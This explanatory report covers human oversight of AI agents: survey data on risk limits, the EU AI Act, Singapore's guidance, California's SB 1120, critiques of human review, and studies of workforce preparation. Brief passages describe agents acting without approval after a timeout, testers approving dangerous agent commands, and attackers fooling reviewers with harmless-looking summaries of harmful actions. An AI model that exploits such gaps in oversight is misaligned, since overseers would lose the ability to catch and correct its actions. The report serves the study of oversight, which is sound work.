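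If about 100 leaders answered in each quarter, the margin of error on the change would be about 12 points either way, so chance alone would not explain a 45-point rise, though a reworded question or a different mix of companies might. The answers also depend on what each company considers high-risk. A company that bars agents only from hiring decisions and one that keeps them away from payments, contracts and customer data could both count as having a ban.

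Other KPMG results make the direction of the change believable, but not its size. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 43 per cent of companies in an earlier survey had named high-risk uses in which agents may not act alone. KPMG also reports that 63 per cent of organisations required human validation of agents' outputs in early 2026, up from 22 per cent a year before. This is a different measure, because a company can require people to validate an agent's work without barring the agent from any type of decision. *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that organisations are paying more attention to governance and security, based on KPMG's global survey of 2,131 leaders in 20 countries.

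A bank shouldn't copy a limit from such a survey. The results reflect what executives report about their companies, and the average company doesn't have the bank's customers or its ability to recover a payment.

### Whether a tolerance statement restrains anyone

Critics can fairly object that many tolerance statements are too vague to rule out any agent. A board that declares a "low appetite for customer harm" could still approve almost any of them. A firm can also deploy an agent, see how many errors it makes and then write a tolerance that allows that many.

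There is some evidence that companies' rules for overriding AI systems are vague. In KPMG's technology survey for the second quarter, only 40 per cent of leaders named a breach of a predefined risk threshold as a trigger for overriding an AI system's output, and 23 per cent said their companies override outputs case by case, without formal criteria. Many firms evidently don't use a risk threshold for this purpose, though some of them may have good rules of a different kind, such as a minimum confidence score.

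Even a precise limit achieves little if nobody monitors the agent. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by Oxford Economics and the accounting and consulting firm EY, 41 per cent said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6 per cent had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). EY advises companies on such controls and set a demanding standard, so the 6 per cent figure probably overstates the gap. Some organisations may have good controls on the few agents that make important decisions.

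The second bank's tolerance is much harder to evade than a general statement because the committee can compare the month's losses with £20,000, and the payment software blocks the 81st unapproved payment of the day. The board's statement can stay vague as long as somebody has to derive a figure from it and the software enforces the limits.

A tolerance written to fit the results is harder to detect. If the agent lost £15,000 during a trial, the committee might set the tolerance at £20,000 so that the launch can go ahead. The bank needs trial results to set some limits, because the safe number of payments depends on how quickly staff notice errors and how much money they recover. But the total loss that the bank and its customers can bear doesn't depend on how well the agent performs, so the committee can set that figure before the trial. The researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial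 likewise fixed their 20 per cent margin before seeing the results. The bank could also use its staff's current losses from misdirected payments as a reference point.

The committee may have good reasons to change the figure later, for example if the bank grows or finds a faster way to recover money. An auditor can compare the dates when the tolerance was set, when the agent launched and when the figure was revised. If the agent lost £25,000 in a month and the committee raised the figure to £30,000 a week later, the auditor should ask what else had changed.

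## Legal minimums: the EU, Singapore and California

An organisation can choose how closely to review its AI agents only within the limits set by law. The European Union (EU) requires oversight of certain uses of AI, regardless of how much risk the organisation is willing to take. California forbids health insurers from letting software refuse care on medical grounds. Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance for agents.

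### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category based on how a system is used, not how capable or independent it is. Some systems qualify because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law covers. Others qualify because their use appears in Annex III. According to INNOQ's *Annex III*, the list includes recruitment, promotion and dismissal, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, admission to education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. None of these areas obviously covers a shop's refund agent or an ordinary coding agent, so the Act lets the organisation decide how much review those agents need.

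A system on the list can avoid the high-risk label if it plays only a minor part. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* gives two of the exemptions, for narrow procedural tasks and for improving work that a person has already finished. Software that only converts CVs to a standard format might qualify.

An AI system can be high-risk under EU law even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission gives the example of a system that recommends candidates to employers and vacancies to jobseekers. That system is high-risk even if employers decide whom to hire, because its recommendations affect which candidates they see. Some cases are harder to classify. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May.

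### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what these overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to an imagined agent that sorts job applications and sends rejections.

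| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | She knows that the agent misreads career breaks, and she can see a sudden rise in rejections |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust a ranking because the agent produced it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell whether a low score means a weak candidate or a missing document |
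| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the agent without losing any applications |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That makes some workforce preparation a legal duty. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, and tell applicants if it uses one in decisions about them.

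The deployer must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. Deployers may organise their own staff within these limits, and the Act does not set a number of reviewers or a time per case.

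### Approval or the power to intervene

Article 14 requires that a person can override or stop the system, which a supervisor can do by watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It does not expressly require a person to approve each action. The Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, supports this reading, as it refers to overseers deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, also suggests that Article 14 does not require human approval for every high-risk system. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. If Article 14 already required approval for every high-risk system, this rule could have just added a second person and would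 hardly have needed to say that nobody may act before a check.

But the power to intervene does little good if the overseer learns of an action too late. Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that cuts off a family's benefits can do harm within days, and a later reversal won't help the family pay rent that was already due. For actions like these, a deployer would struggle to call its oversight effective unless a person checked the action first or the system delayed it long enough for someone to step in.

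Suppose the recruiter's agent rejects 2,700 of 3,000 applicants. At three minutes each, approving every rejection would take her 135 hours. The company might instead hold all the rejections for two days while she checks one in ten, which takes 13.5 hours. She could still override any of them, so the arrangement arguably satisfies Article 14. But nobody would review the other 2,430 rejections, and an applicant the agent wrongly rejected would have little reason to suspect a mistake. The sample protects the unchecked applicants only if it reveals a pattern of errors and the recruiter then reopens their cases.

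No regulator or court has had to decide whether that is enough, because the duties do not apply yet. Other laws can require more. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows EU countries to keep or adopt rules that protect workers better.

### The postponed timetable

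The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Other parts of the Act, including its bans on certain practices, already apply.

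A system already in use when the duties start generally falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces this rule, along with a later deadline for certain large public IT systems. An employer that introduces a hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid the duties for as long as the design stays much the same. That may not be long, because suppliers often replace the model inside an agent, and a new model might count as a significant change in design. An employer that plans to keep updating its agent would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

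### Singapore's guidance

Singapore announced its governance framework for agents in January 2026 as guidance to organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA had published version 1.5 by May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again in June. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, add technical controls, and prepare the people who use it. Each organisation then judges for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

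IMDA is more specific than the AI Act about when a person should approve an action. It recommends approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as making payments, sending messages or permanently deleting data
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal
- anything for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount

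IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the approver cannot be reached or no approval policy covers the action. That default would have ruled out the Claude Code release that let the agent carry on after about 60 seconds without an answer.

The framework's case studies show how much companies can differ while following the same advice. Dayos lets its agent resolve 60 per cent of IT requests without an engineer and bars it from only 10 per cent. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. That is probably closer review than Article 14 would require of the imagined hiring agent, even though X0PA faces no European deadline. But companies volunteer for case studies, so these examples are weak evidence of what a typical firm does.

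### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Singapore also hosted the meeting of researchers, companies and officials that led to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles, the last on human oversight. They argue that people cannot approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions, so organisations should choose the points at which a person decides, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches, or use other AI systems to help check it.

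The principle also calls for graduated autonomy, so that an agent's freedom is "earned rather than granted by default". Bengio and colleagues make developers responsible for building a way to pause an agent and ask a person. The deploying organisation chooses which kinds of oversight to combine.

The principle does not specify how long an agent's record must be or what error rate is low enough. As in Utah, a short clean record may not rule out many serious errors.

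The two parts of the principle can also conflict. An agent that has made 10,000 correct payments has earned some autonomy, but a payment to a fraudster is still just as hard to recover. The organisation could stop requiring approval for small payments and keep requiring it for larger ones.

A good record under normal conditions also doesn't show that an agent, or its reviewer, can withstand an attack. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

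More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Companies that sell agents benefit when customers have to approve fewer actions, so they have a stake in the claim that step-by-step approval is breaking down. The evidence from Claude Code supports that claim for routine commands, but it comes from Anthropic.

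Regulators can issue and revise guidance faster than law. IMDA revised its framework within four months, while the EU's duties, first proposed in 2021, have yet to take effect. But companies can ignore guidance with few consequences. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant in Singapore, she has no claim against the employer for breaking the framework, although she may have one under other laws.

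### California's rule on refusing care

California's Senate Bill 1120, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), limits how health insurers can use AI to decide whether requested care is medically necessary. An AI system or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify the request. That reviewer must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

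The law took effect on 1 January 2025 and also covers insurers' contractors, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. A health plan that wilfully breaks it commits a crime, as the California Legislature (2025) notes in its summary of the bill.

The ban does not mention approvals, and another provision lets an insurer's staff approve requests without a licence. Some lawyers nevertheless read the law as covering approvals too, including Brown and Grimm (2025) in *Healthcare AI 2025*. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) likewise describes it as requiring a professional's judgment when insurers use AI to approve or deny treatment. They can point to a sentence that reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for licensed professionals, but that sentence refers back to a rule that restricts only denials and modifications, so the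 narrower reading fits the text better. An insurer whose software approves requests by itself still takes some legal risk, because the law never expressly permits it.

### Why the law checks only refusals

Supporters of the bill worried about patients losing care they need. Insurers denied about a quarter of health insurance claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) cites reports of insurers using algorithms to refuse necessary treatment. A supporter quoted by the California State Senate argued that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and needs.

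These arguments would also justify checking approvals, since software that misunderstands a patient can approve the wrong operation. The stronger reason for treating denials differently is that a wrongful denial saves the insurer money while harming the patient, who may get sicker while she appeals. Insurers already have a motive to look for wrongful approvals, because they lose money on them, and the patient's own doctor has recommended the treatment. Leaving approvals to software gets care to patients sooner and lets the insurer's clinicians spend their time on denials.

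The same rule would work badly for Utah's renewal agent, because a wrong approval can injure the patient, while any case the agent doesn't approve goes to a doctor.

### Errors the California rule leaves unchecked

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests. Its software approves 8,000 and sends the other 2,000 to clinicians with a recommendation to deny. If 1 per cent of the approvals are wrong, 80 patients may get treatment they don't need, and some could suffer complications from it. Other customers will share the cost through their premiums. The insurer must review the software's performance periodically, so it might notice a pattern, but by then many of the patients will have been treated.

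Wrongful denials can also get through. If 300 of the recommended denials are wrong and the clinicians catch 60 per cent of them, 120 patients lose care they should have had. The law requires a clinician to consider each case, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors to catch. A clinician who sees the software's recommendation first may be inclined to agree with it, and the insurer has little financial reason to correct her because wrongful denials save it money.

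California adds some protection. The insurer must explain a denial in writing and tell the patient how to challenge it. It must also give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which makes careless approval of the software's advice more embarrassing. The insurer must normally decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, and within 72 hours when the patient's health is in serious danger, so it can't leave requests in a queue. But an insurer with too few clinicians can meet these deadlines by giving each case less time.

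### Ben Green's objection

All these rules depend on people noticing when an AI system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they require overseers to do things people do not do reliably, such as judging when to reject an algorithm's advice. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

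For example, a benefits agency might buy software that wrongly refuses 5 per cent of claims. After complaints, the agency has an official review every refusal before it is issued. If the official catches one wrong refusal in five, the agency still wrongly refuses 4 per cent of claims. But it can now describe each refusal as a human decision and blame the official for mistakes. Without the official, it might have had to repair the software or stop using it.

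Others have made similar complaints about the AI Act. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, claims there is no evidence that such oversight works.

Defenders of the Act can answer the charge that oversight excuses bad software by pointing to its other requirements. High-risk systems must also meet accuracy and robustness requirements, and Article 14 directs overseers in particular to the risks that remain after those measures. A supplier can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because someone will be watching it. This is a good answer, provided that regulators enforce the other requirements.

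The Act also partly accounts for human weakness by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias and that deployers choose trained people. This is less convincing, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands even though they knew somebody was evaluating them. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the human in the loop "needs a real job", which is a better aim than awareness.

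Another reply is that people sometimes have information the software lacks. A clinician can phone a patient's doctor and learn that the patient has already tried the cheaper treatment. Green's objection is weaker for such tasks if the clinician has time to call. It is strongest where reviewers have a long queue and see only what the system shows them. How well people can oversee a system therefore has to be tested for each task, and Green proposes much the same. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to democratic review before adoption.

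Democratic review makes sense for a benefits agency but would be excessive for a shop's refund agent, while the demand for evidence that human review works applies to both. IMDA comes closest to making this demand. It recommends that organisations track how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, though neither figure shows how many errors the reviewers miss. Neither the AI Act nor SB 1120 requires an organisation to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch. A regulator could ask a California insurer to measure this by planting errors, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks, and to report the result.

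## Workplace rollouts: does preparing people matter as much as the technology?

The EU's AI Act requires some workforce preparation, and Singapore's framework recommends it. Many consultants and executives claim that preparation matters as much to the result as the technology does.

The evidence partly supports the idea that preparing people matters as much as the technology. Companies with the same AI tools can get very different results depending on how they reorganise work around them. Short training courses have a much weaker record. Few studies compare the effects of the tool and of preparation directly. In one that did, a 2023 experiment with consultants, the tool mattered far more than preparation on tasks that suited it.

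### How to test the claim

A testable version of the claim is that, for a given tool, differences in training, job design and management change the result about as much as differences between tools do. An insurer with 40 claims teams could test this by giving 20 teams last year's agent and 20 teams a new one. Within each group, it would give half the teams a one-hour introduction and the other half a week of training and redesigned jobs. Suppose the teams then handled this many claims correctly per day:

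| | One-hour introduction | Week of training and redesigned jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent | 50 | 58 |
| New agent | 60 | 75 |

In this invented case, the new agent adds 10 claims a day when teams get only the short introduction, and better preparation adds 8 when they keep the old agent, so separately the two matter about equally. Together they add 25, because well-prepared teams get more out of the new agent. The extra 7 claims come from the combination, so there is no correct way to divide the whole gain between people and technology.

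The answer also depends on what the insurer compares. The technology would probably look far more important if half the teams had no agent, and preparation would look trivial if the teams differed only in having one hour of training or two.

Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on people and processes, recommends that companies put 10 per cent of their effort into algorithms, 20 per cent into technology and data, and 70 per cent into people and processes. The split is advice on dividing effort, not a measure of how much each part contributes to the results. Retraining staff can take most of the effort because it is slow, even if the software produces most of the gain.

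### Encouragement and training in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, analyse a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where AI chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. They compare workers in the same occupation, with similar age, gender and experience, whose employers had taken different steps.

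| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Supplied a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

In these figures, encouragement and training were associated with larger increases in use than supplying the tool was. But the workers could already use public chatbots such as ChatGPT, so a company version was a modest change in technology. The table also measures whether people used a chatbot, which doesn't show whether their work improved.

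Workers who used chatbots reported larger time savings and better quality work when their employers encouraged use. They reported smaller gains when employers provided training or a company chatbot without encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers may offer these mainly to prevent misuse. Training may also bring in people who have less to gain from a chatbot, which would lower the average benefit among users even if the training helped everyone.

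Employers that encourage AI may also be better managed in other ways, so Humlum and Vestergaard treat their comparison as descriptive, although the pattern persists when they account for a firm's age, size and productivity. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), telling workers how useful experts thought ChatGPT could be for their jobs changed their beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they used it. Many workers said that employers' restrictions or a need for training held them back. An employer's encouragement may work partly by giving people permission to use AI.

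Humlum and Vestergaard also checked official records of pay and working hours. They found no effect on either two years after ChatGPT's launch, and their estimates rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent. This was also true at workplaces that combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training. A firm could have increased its output or profit without its workers' pay or hours changing. Still, getting 93 per cent of workers to try a tool doesn't guarantee a large economic effect.

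The survey found that chatbots created new work. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks workers described involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. An employer that counts on a rollout to save hours also has to find time for this work.

### Two experiments that kept the tool constant

A field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups provides the strongest support for the claim. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) randomly chose some of the firms to receive case studies of how other companies had reorganised production around AI. The other firms attended workshops on general entrepreneurship instead. All the firms had access to advanced AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

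The firms that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, particularly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for labour did not change. These firms were chosen at random, so better management beforehand is unlikely to explain the results.

The largest gains were in the top tenth of firms, so the revenue figure doesn't mean that a typical firm nearly doubled its sales. Suppose nine startups earn $1,000 each and one earns $11,000, for an average of $2,000. If the top startup's revenue rises to $29,000 and the others' stays the same, the average rises to $3,800, or 1.9 times as much.

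A startup's founders can also reorganise the whole company in a few weeks, which is impossible for a bank with thousands of employees, old software and regulated procedures. The experiment tested ideas about where to use AI, and it provides little evidence about training because every firm received the technical training.

A badly designed procedure can make results worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Working in pairs, they had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

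Of the 97 pairs who worked freely, 93 produced a document, compared with 71 of the 97 who had to follow the procedure. The freely written plans also scored higher, averaging 15.6 points out of 22 compared with 10.7. Many pairs failed at the first step because they couldn't connect to each other, but even those who followed the procedure as intended scored below the free pairs.

The size of this difference is uncertain. An AI model graded the plans and gave longer ones higher scores, and accounting for length reduces the gap from about 5 points to 3.3. All the free pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so tiredness may also have contributed. But Farach and colleagues calculate that its effect would need to be about three times as strong as the largest known time-of-day effects to explain the whole gap.

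The same employees then wrote a second document individually. Half had received ordinary instruction in Copilot's features, and half had learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and refine its answers in conversation. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was also too easy to reveal much difference between the groups, since 68 per cent of the documents got full marks. The thought-partner group had a higher share of documents with full marks, 77 per cent against 62, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the results, and more than half of that group had handed in nothing.

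### Training and the AI's mistakes

In 2023, BCG let researchers test GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on 758 of its consultants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. About half the consultants developed a new shoe, a task that suited the model. The rest had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. Their spreadsheet pointed to the wrong brand, and they could find the right one only by reading interview notes carefully.

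Dell’Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report these results:

| Group | Quality of work on the shoe task | Correct answers on the brand task |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Baseline | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 29.9% higher | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and overview | 33.9% higher | 60% |

On the shoe task, GPT-4 raised quality by about 30 per cent of the baseline, and the overview added only 4 points more. This counts against the claim that preparing people matters as much as the technology. But the comparison favours the technology, because a short overview is about the weakest preparation a company could offer, and GPT-4 was compared with the weakest alternative, having no AI.

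On the brand task, GPT-4 made consultants less accurate, and those who had also received the overview did worst. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups is only weak evidence that the overview did harm, because a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in twelve. But the overview didn't protect consultants from the model's error. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that they tended to trust the AI's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. Graders who didn't know the right answer also found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a manager reviewing such work would have had little warning.

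The overview taught people to write prompts, which may explain why it didn't help them catch errors. A later study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had much longer preparation, a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

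Doctors who received the faulty advice scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The effect of reading bad advice was probably larger, because half of the faulty group's cases contained no inserted error and only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes. The quality of the advice made a large difference even though all the doctors had taken the 20-hour course. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

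A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, changed what doctors saw on the screen. It gave 72 doctors trained to use AI advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each piece of advice, based on the judgments of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. For a company whose staff have already taken a course, adding similar information to the screen may be a better investment than a second course.

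### What expertise adds when people direct an agent

Most of these studies involved chatbots or assistants that only produce text. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 in which people directed the coding agent Claude Code. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can tell the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notices when the agent gets one wrong.

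Novices achieved verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions. Users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. A coding background mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34 per cent of the time, and people in other jobs 29 per cent.

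If these figures are right, a working knowledge of the job is the most useful preparation for directing an agent. An experienced returns clerk who has never used an agent may supervise a refund agent better than a new employee who has just taken an AI course. The clerk wouldn't need to be an expert, since most of the gain came between novice and intermediate.

The study could exaggerate the value of expertise because an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons might have made the user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, but did not randomly assign expertise. The study also observed what people already knew, so an employer can't use it to estimate how much a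 training course would raise success.

### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Two companies cut back on customer-service staff after introducing AI and later wanted people again. The public record points mainly to mistakes other than the AI itself or poor workforce preparation, though commentators often blame one or the other.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate and that the jobs were not redundant.

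Both sides could have been right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total grows by more than that for other reasons. But the bank's own figure doesn't obviously justify 45 cuts. If an employee answers 40 calls a day, 2,000 calls are a week's work for ten people. The bank may have expected further savings, or the calls may have been unusually long, but it clearly misjudged how many people it would still need.

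The forecast was wrong. The bank hasn't published the bot's error rate, so outsiders can't judge the technology, and nothing suggests that better training for the 45 employees would have prevented the mistake. The bank could have avoided it by running the bot for a few months and counting the calls that still reached people before deciding about jobs.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that the assistant resolved a typical case in under two minutes, down from 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 per cent. Klarna, which relied heavily on outside contractors for customer service, reduced their number. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too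 much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept using the assistant and said later in 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. But management had chosen the wrong target, and the technology could not handle the cases that needed a person. A short average chat looks like good service even if some customers give up without an answer, and those customers may not ask again.

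A company could also easily misjudge the staff it needs from a figure like Klarna's two-thirds. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 enquiries a day. Of these, 700 are simple and take an employee 5 minutes each, while 300 are difficult and take 15 minutes each. The total is 8,000 minutes of work, enough for 20 employees who each spend 400 minutes a day on enquiries. If an AI agent handles two-thirds of the enquiries, all of them simple, it saves about 3,300 minutes, or 42 per cent of the work. The firm still needs 12 people, but a manager who cut staff by two-thirds would keep only seven.

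Those 12 people would also have a different job. They would no longer get simple enquiries between the difficult ones, and each customer might already be annoyed after ten minutes with the agent. Preparation matters here because the firm has to choose people who can handle such cases, train them, and give them the authority to solve the problem. But good preparation wouldn't let seven people do the work of 12.

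### The case for the technology

Better tools may need less preparation. In Anthropic's data, the share of coding sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent in seven months. Improving models probably explain part of the drop, though users may have brought different work. Auto mode in Claude Code is a clearer example. Its classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, and users did not have to learn to read prompts more carefully.

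An AI tool can replace some of what a colleague contributes. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Few training courses are likely to help as much as adding a second person.

Technology can also provide the preparation. At a call centre studied in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (2025), an AI tool gave feedback on employees' performance to guide their training. Calls became 10 per cent shorter, and customer satisfaction rose slightly. These results could reasonably count as a success for both the training and the tool.

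However, some preparation is still necessary as tools improve. A newer model may require no lessons in writing prompts, but it can't decide which cases a bank's staff should handle themselves or how many staff the bank needs. As agents improve, companies may do better to spend less on general AI courses and more on these decisions. Some people will still have to catch an agent's rarer mistakes, and they may lose the skill to do so if they seldom handle cases themselves.

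### Why profit surveys don't settle it

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent, even though AI models had improved greatly over the same period. One possible explanation is that the technology was good enough but companies had failed to prepare their people.

The figure can't support that conclusion. It counts companies that report any effect. If 370 of 1,000 companies gained a little last year and the same 370 gained five times as much this year, the share would stay at 37 per cent. Different companies may also answer each year, and executives may not know how much of their profit is due to AI.

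Even an accurate figure would have several possible explanations. A company may save time without saving money because employees use the time for other work, as 85 per cent of the Danish chatbot users said they did. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), an evidence review by the UN's labour agency, finds that productivity gains are real but uneven and often unverified, and that workers report saving a few per cent of their hours. Savings that small can easily go unnoticed in a company's accounts. Competition may also force companies to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices, however well they trained their staff. And some agents may still make too many mistakes on the work that matters most for profit.

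Trials now under way should give better evidence about training. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) is the plan for a trial at a global bank that runs until June 2027. It will test whether targeted training helps employees who have access to generative AI perform better in a job that depends on relationships. In *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro and colleagues (2026) plan to test training and nudges on employees who have access to AI but don't use it.

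Both trials vary the preparation, so they can show whether it helps but not whether it helps as much as a better tool would. A large company about to replace its agent could test this by introducing the new agent and the new training to different teams in a random order and comparing the teams' results, including errors, before every team has both.

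## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

A clerk who has decided refunds for years can usually recognise a bad one. Once an AI agent decides most of them, she gets less practice, and she may start to miss errors just as the shop comes to depend on her to catch them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

### Bainbridge's argument

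The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people the rest. In practice, people watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
2. Skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator corrects a process with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long spell of monitoring he may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often.
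3. Doing the work keeps a person informed about the current situation. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.
4. People usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine work.

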